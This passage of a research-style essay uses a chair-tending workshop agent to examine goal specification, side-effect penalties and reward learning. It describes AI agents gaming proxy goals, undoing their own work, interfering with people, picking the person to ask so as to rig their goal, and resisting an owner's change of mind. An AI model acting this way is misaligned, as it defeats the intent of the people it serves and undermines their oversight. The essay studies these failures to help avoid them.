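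Nate Soares objected that the training could easily produce goals about other things, such as glittering objects, stones cut in a particular style, or being near diamonds, which would lead to much the same behavior during training. He argued that a far more capable agent might pursue such goals by filling the universe with something that isn't diamond. Turner replied that these goals could exist alongside a goal about diamonds, and that an agent with a strong desire for diamonds would reject a plan that produced none. Another critic noted that the training rewarded the agent for approaching diamonds but not for creating them. Turner agreed and said trainers could add tasks that rewarded creating diamonds.

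Neither side had an experiment to settle the matter. Soares's worry is a case of splintering, since diamonds, glitter and cut stones occur together in jewelry stores but not everywhere. Turner's contrasting examples would help with the alternatives the trainers thought of, but probably less with those they didn't.

Turner's approach also works better for an agent that makes things than for one that looks after them. An agent that makes chairs can stick to typical ones and never produce a doubtful case. The workshop's agent has to deal with whatever happens to its four chairs, even if woodworm or a saw leaves one of them a doubtful case.

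### What trained models have learned about objects

Some evidence suggests that different minds arrive at similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have already narrowed down most of the possible meanings. Researchers have also found what appear to be human concepts inside neural networks, and Huh and colleagues suggested in 2024 that different networks develop similar internal representations. This makes it plausible that a new model would still contain something close to "chair". It is weaker evidence that the model would classify half a chair the same way, because two concepts can apply to nearly all the same objects and still differ on that one.

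More recent comparisons have found that people and models classify things differently. In May 2026, researchers reported that models sometimes classified words as vehicles or clothing, vegetables as fruit, and harmless things as weapons. An agent that made similar errors could follow its goal faithfully and still apply it to the wrong objects.

Ordinary tests may miss such differences. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams designed for people are valid tests of a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. Otherwise, a good score may give only an illusion of understanding. For example, people who can explain what a chair is will rarely count a chair sawn in half as two chairs, so a test designer might not think to check for that mistake. A model could give the same explanation and still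 make it. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) notes that researchers have faced the same question about animals and infants, whose behavior can also be interpreted in more than one way.

An agent might also have useful concepts that people lack. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim uses the example of move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players can explain the move afterward but have trouble generalizing from it. The workshop's agent might similarly discover an unnamed pattern of vibrations that predicts which joints will fail. The owner would probably be glad for the agent to use this pattern to decide which chair to repair first. But if the agent began to value the pattern itself, it could damp the vibrations and leave the joints to fail.

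## How do different ways of writing the goal fare under division, repair and replacement?

A designer who writes a goal for the workshop's agent can't wait for philosophers to agree about chairs. The comparison below takes five goals that an owner might plausibly approve and scores them after the same events. It is an illustration with invented events, not an experiment. The owner is away for 30 days, and the agent's score is one of these numbers:

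- **Chair wood:** the kilograms of wood in chairs or pieces of chairs when the owner returns.
- **Working chairs:** the number of chairs that are in one piece, with nothing broken, when the owner returns.
- **Chair-days:** the number of days that each working chair lasts during the month, added up over all the chairs.
- **Seats:** the number of people who could sit down at once on the worst day of the month.
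- **Heirloom:** 1 if the heirloom exists in one piece when the owner returns, and 0 otherwise.

All the changes happen to the heirloom chair, starting after the tenth day. The chair has ten parts, each weighing half a kilogram. The carpenter replaces parts at night, so the chair is ready for use by morning, and keeps the old parts in the loft.

| What happens | Chair wood | Working chairs | Chair-days | Seats | Heirloom |
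|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 4 | 120 | 4 | 1 |
| Someone saws the heirloom in half | 20 | 3 | 100 | 3 | 0 |
| A leg breaks, and the carpenter glues it a week later | 20 | 4 | 113 | 3 | 1 |
| The carpenter replaces one leg | 20.5 | 4 | 120 | 4 | 1 |
| The carpenter replaces all ten parts in ten nights | 25 | 4 | 120 | 4 | 1 by its history, 0 by its wood |
| The same, and the carpenter then rebuilds the old parts into a chair | 25 | 5 | 130 | 4 | 1 by either rule, but for different chairs |
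| A mover packs the heirloom flat for a week | 20 | 4 | 113 | 3 | 1, unless packing ended it for good |

The amount of chair wood never falls. It rises whenever the carpenter replaces something, because the old parts in the loft still count.

The number of working chairs falls after the sawing but not after either of the week-long interruptions. An agent with this goal could leave a broken chair on the floor for most of the month, as long as the chair was mended by the time the owner came home. With chair-days, the agent has a reason to call the carpenter at once, because it loses a point for each day of delay. With the seat count, the score can't get back to 4 after one day with only three seats, so the agent has little reason to mend the chair except as a spare in case another one breaks.

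Only the heirloom column needs a rule for tracing one chair through its repairs. Chair-days don't need one, because adding up the days each chair lasts gives the same total as adding up the number of chairs on each day. If one chair lasts ten days and a new one replaces it for the other 20, the total is 30, the same as if a single chair had lasted all month. The agent therefore doesn't have to solve the ship of Theseus puzzle. This works only because the score is proportional to time. If an owner who valued old furniture squared each chair's days before adding them up, one chair would score 900 and the pair would score 500, so the agent would have to know whether a repaired chair was the same chair.

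### Cheap ways to score well

Only the heirloom's score has an upper limit, so an agent that tries to maximize any of the others may find methods the owner never considered.

| Goal | A cheap way to score well | What the owner comes home to |
|---|---|---|
| Chair wood, measured on a scale | Leave the chairs in the rain to soak up water | Heavy chairs that have begun to rot |
| Working chairs | Saw up the chairs and carve very small ones | Thousands of chairs for dolls |
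| Chair-days | Carve the small chairs on the first day and seal them in a box | The same chairs, carefully preserved |
| Seats | Lay planks across crates | Plenty of places to sit and perhaps no chairs |
| Heirloom | Lock it in a vault and ignore everything else | One chair that nobody can use |

A chair one-tenth as tall as an ordinary one, with the same proportions, has one-thousandth of its volume. It weighs 5 g, so 20 kg of wood would make 4,000 of them, ignoring waste. The designer could rule out such small chairs by requiring each chair to hold an adult at a normal height. The agent might then make 20 one-kilogram stools, and the designer would have to decide whether a stool is a chair.

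Capping the score at four chairs helps more, but if one of the four breaks, carving a doll's chair from a scrap may still be cheaper than hiring a carpenter. Combining the cap with a minimum size works better than using either alone.

### The paperclip maximizer

The best-known goal of this type is about paperclips. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* describes an imaginary agent whose utility is proportional to the number of paperclips times the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. This is the chair-days goal with a different object and no end date. To this agent, a billion paperclips that last one second each are worth as much as one that lasts about 32 years. The agent would have no reason to prefer an old paperclip to a new one, and it would seek energy and matter, including the matter in people, to make more.

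According to a comment on Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, people also use the phrase for any AI whose goal is not close enough to what humans want, even if nobody could state that goal briefly.

Participants in an online forum disagreed about whether even "paperclip" is easy to define. One thought a shape to copy would take up no more than about a hundred bytes. Another objected that the number depends on the language of the description, since an AI doesn't start with words for shape or material. The same participant also said that a paperclip's size, density and ability to hold paper may matter. Someone then offered a recipe in which 10 cm of steel wire, 1 mm thick, is bent into three half-circles, all in the same direction, to form an inward spiral.

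The recipe's measurements are wrong. Each bend uses half a centimeter of wire, so the three half-circles are equally wide, and the second brings the wire back onto its first segment. A spiral needs bends of different widths. A person would see what the writer meant and correct the measurements, but a machine that followed them exactly would produce a tangle.

Another proposal was to collect a million paperclips, find the 10,000 most similar ones, and accept anything that falls within their range on every measurement. A critic objected that the same method, applied to people, would exclude many of them. The proposal's defender replied that leaving out some real paperclips does no harm. That is a good answer for an agent that only makes paperclips, but the workshop's agent would have no reason to protect an unusual chair that its rule left out. Another participant concluded more generally that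 paperclips seem easy to define because so few of the differences between them matter to people.

### Does a new vase make up for a broken one?

All five goals leave out most of what is in the workshop. If there is a vase on the floor between the agent and a burning chair, none of them gives the agent a reason to walk around it. A list of everything the agent should leave alone would be endless, so researchers have looked for a general penalty for side effects, which are changes the agent doesn't need to make to achieve its goal.

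Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed comparing what the agent can still bring about with what it could have brought about otherwise. Let s be the current state of the world and s′ a baseline, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y and γ is a number such as 0.9. It is 0 if the agent can't get there at all. (This is the version for a world without chance events.) The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the model:

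d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σᵧ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state y. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus β × d, where β sets how much side effects matter. With a suitable β, the agent will walk around a vase to avoid the penalty for breaking it, but will still break eggs if its task is to make an omelette. Averaging over all states also makes the penalty depend on the amount of damage. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can restore the baseline, is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred.

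Suppose the agent breaks the vase and replaces it with an identical one. Breaking and replacing each take one step, γ is 0.9, and the baseline is the room with the original vase intact.

If the model records only whether there is an intact vase, it has two states, "vase" and "no vase". After the accident, the agent needs one step to get back to "vase", so that state's reachability falls from 1 to 0.9. The reachability of "no vase" rises, but increases don't count toward the penalty, which is (0.1 + 0)/2, or 0.05. Once the new vase is in place, the current state is the same as the baseline, so the penalty is 0.

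If the model records which vase it is, it has three states: "original vase", "no vase" and "replacement vase". After the accident, the agent can never reach "original vase" again, so that state's reachability falls from 1 to 0. No other state becomes harder to reach, so the penalty is 1/3. Buying the replacement doesn't bring the original back, so the penalty stays at 1/3.

| What the model records | Penalty after the accident | Penalty after the replacement |
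|---|---|---|
| Whether there is an intact vase | 0.05 | 0 |
| Which vase it is | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The formula is the same in both rows. The designer's choice of states determines whether the agent treats the vase as an interchangeable member of a kind or as a particular object, and would also determine whether it could swap the heirloom for a replica without penalty. Adding detail to the states doesn't solve the problem. Alex Turner notes in his post *Worrying about the Vase* that the universe never returns to exactly the same arrangement. If the states recorded every particle, nearly everything the agent did would count as an irreversible loss.

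In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Krakovna what would happen if the agent fixed the vase. Krakovna answered that the time needed for the repair still makes an intact vase less reachable than it would have been. This effect is the 0.05 in the table, and it lasts only until the repair is finished. Krakovna also thought that a useful penalty probably can't be independent of what people value. In an example from Stuart Armstrong, an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Something is lost only if the water was special, and the penalty can reflect this only if the model distinguishes special water from ordinary water.

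### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in small simulated worlds. In one world, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person. An agent that compared the current state with the starting state took the sushi off the belt, because eating it would remove options that existed at the start. In the workshop, such an agent might stop the owner from burning an unwanted chair.

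Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing avoids this interference, but it can lead the agent to undo its own work. When the agent's task was to rescue a vase from the belt, it sometimes collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The 2018 paper therefore recommended comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. Krakovna later changed her mind because this baseline includes any damage already done. In the two-state model above, the agent would be penalized 0.05 for breaking the vase and another 0.05 for replacing it.

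*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) returns to the baseline of doing nothing from the start. The reason it gives for caring about side effects is that people may later want something else done in the same place, such as putting flowers in the vase. In a world without chance events, rewarding the agent for preserving its ability to do such tasks creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The exact method caused no side effects or interference in the worlds where it could run, but it ran out of memory in the largest one. In that world, an approximation with a small neural network still caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent with no penalty.

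A goal that accounts for future tasks still requires a choice about whether a replacement counts as the same object. A replacement vase holds flowers just as well, so the agent loses nothing unless one of the possible tasks requires the original. The same is true of attainable utility preservation, which penalizes changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other objectives. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that breaking a vase interferes with every objective involving vases, and reports that even randomly generated objectives made agents cautious. But if the agent's observations of the two vases are identical, no objective defined on those observations can favor the original.

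The same question arises for files, which current AI agents damage more often than physical objects such as vases. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classified 536 software tools by how far someone could undo their effects. In one of their tests, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back its earlier contents but erased changes that someone else had made since. In another, deleting a newly created database table left behind an internal table that had not been there before. To say whether a recovery was exact, they had to list which parts of the system they were comparing.

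### Asking about unclear cases

If the designer can't decide in advance whether the heirloom is replaceable, the agent could ask the owner. Arbital recommends this over acting on a weighted mixture of the possible meanings, especially when they call for different plans. In the earlier fire, the agent was 70% confident that the owner cared about the original wood, so saving the rebuilt chair had an expected score of 0.7. An honest answer would raise that to 1, a gain of up to 0.3 after subtracting any loss from the delay. In a fire, the delay might lose everything, so it makes sense to ask before the owner leaves.

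*Small agents should know what their tools do* (October 2026) trained language-model agents to be careful with tools, then tested them on unfamiliar tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant. It reports that no version learned to ask and concludes, in line with earlier work, that agents have to learn about vague requests from examples.

Asking too often is also a problem. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval policy to records of 1,209 ordinary tasks, and it would have interrupted the user 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per task. People who face many requests may stop thinking about each one. Sufi reviewed a sample of the tool ratings, and 139 of the 148 final ratings were AI suggestions that Sufi had approved in batches. The paper acknowledges that some of the suggestions contained errors. This was one reviewer, but an owner who is asked a hundred questions about chair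 legs might well approve changes in batches too.

An agent that benefits from a certain answer may also choose whom to ask. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor brings 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask. In the workshop, suppose someone has sawn all four chairs in half. The owner would count each half as 0 chairs, and a cousin would count it as 0.5. An agent that may ask either of them will ask the cousin and score 4 instead of 0.

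### Treating the boundary as a historical fact

To remedy this, Arbital suggests that the agent treat the boundaries of its categories as a historical fact. For example, "chair" could mean whatever the owner meant by it on the day of the order. The agent could investigate that fact by asking questions or reading old letters, but nothing it did later could change it. Persuading the owner to call a log a chair therefore wouldn't help the agent achieve its goal.

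Armstrong and colleagues define this property more exactly. A way of learning a goal is "uninfluenceable" if the correct goal depends only on what the world is like, so that the agent's actions affect only how much it knows about the goal. A weaker property, "unriggable", requires only that the agent can't change its goal on average. A chess example shows why this is not enough. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the flip, it can choose to reverse the goal, so that it wants its own side to lose. Either way, there is an even chance that it will want white to win, so the goal is the same on average. But the agent will choose the reversal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

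According to Yudkowsky, a paperclip maximizer wouldn't rewrite its utility function to want something else, because it judges the change by its present goal and expects fewer paperclips to result. The danger comes from a goal defined by something the agent can influence, such as "whatever the owner calls a chair". Adding a date to that phrase removes much of the danger with few drawbacks.

A fixed boundary still has two problems. If the owner has never had an opinion about half a chair, there is no fact for the agent to discover, and the designer has to supply a default. The boundary also has to work when the agent's model changes. TurnTrout proposed penalizing an agent whenever it changes what kind of thing an object is, except for changes on an approved list. In 100 simulated worlds, an agent with this penalty broke nothing, while an ordinary one broke more than 80 vases. But TurnTrout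 pointed out that an agent forbidden to break up a tile floor might come to represent the floor as many separate tiles, and the penalty would then not stop it from removing them. Similarly, an agent that came to represent a chair as ten separate parts could take it apart without penalty, even though the meaning of "chair" had not changed.

Fixing the meaning of "chair" on the day of the order also doesn't stop the agent from rearranging the wood to fit that meaning. If the owner's word included chairs for dolls that day, the agent could make 4,000 of them and each would count as a chair.

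Finally, owners change their minds for good reasons. Someone who called the heirloom irreplaceable in June may find in July that it is full of woodworm and prefer a replica. An agent bound to the June meaning would resist the replacement. TurnTrout suggests that an agent should be able to propose additions to its approved list but be indifferent to whether people accept them. The workshop's agent could similarly treat a change of mind as a new order that takes effect when the owner gives it, and get no credit for causing it.
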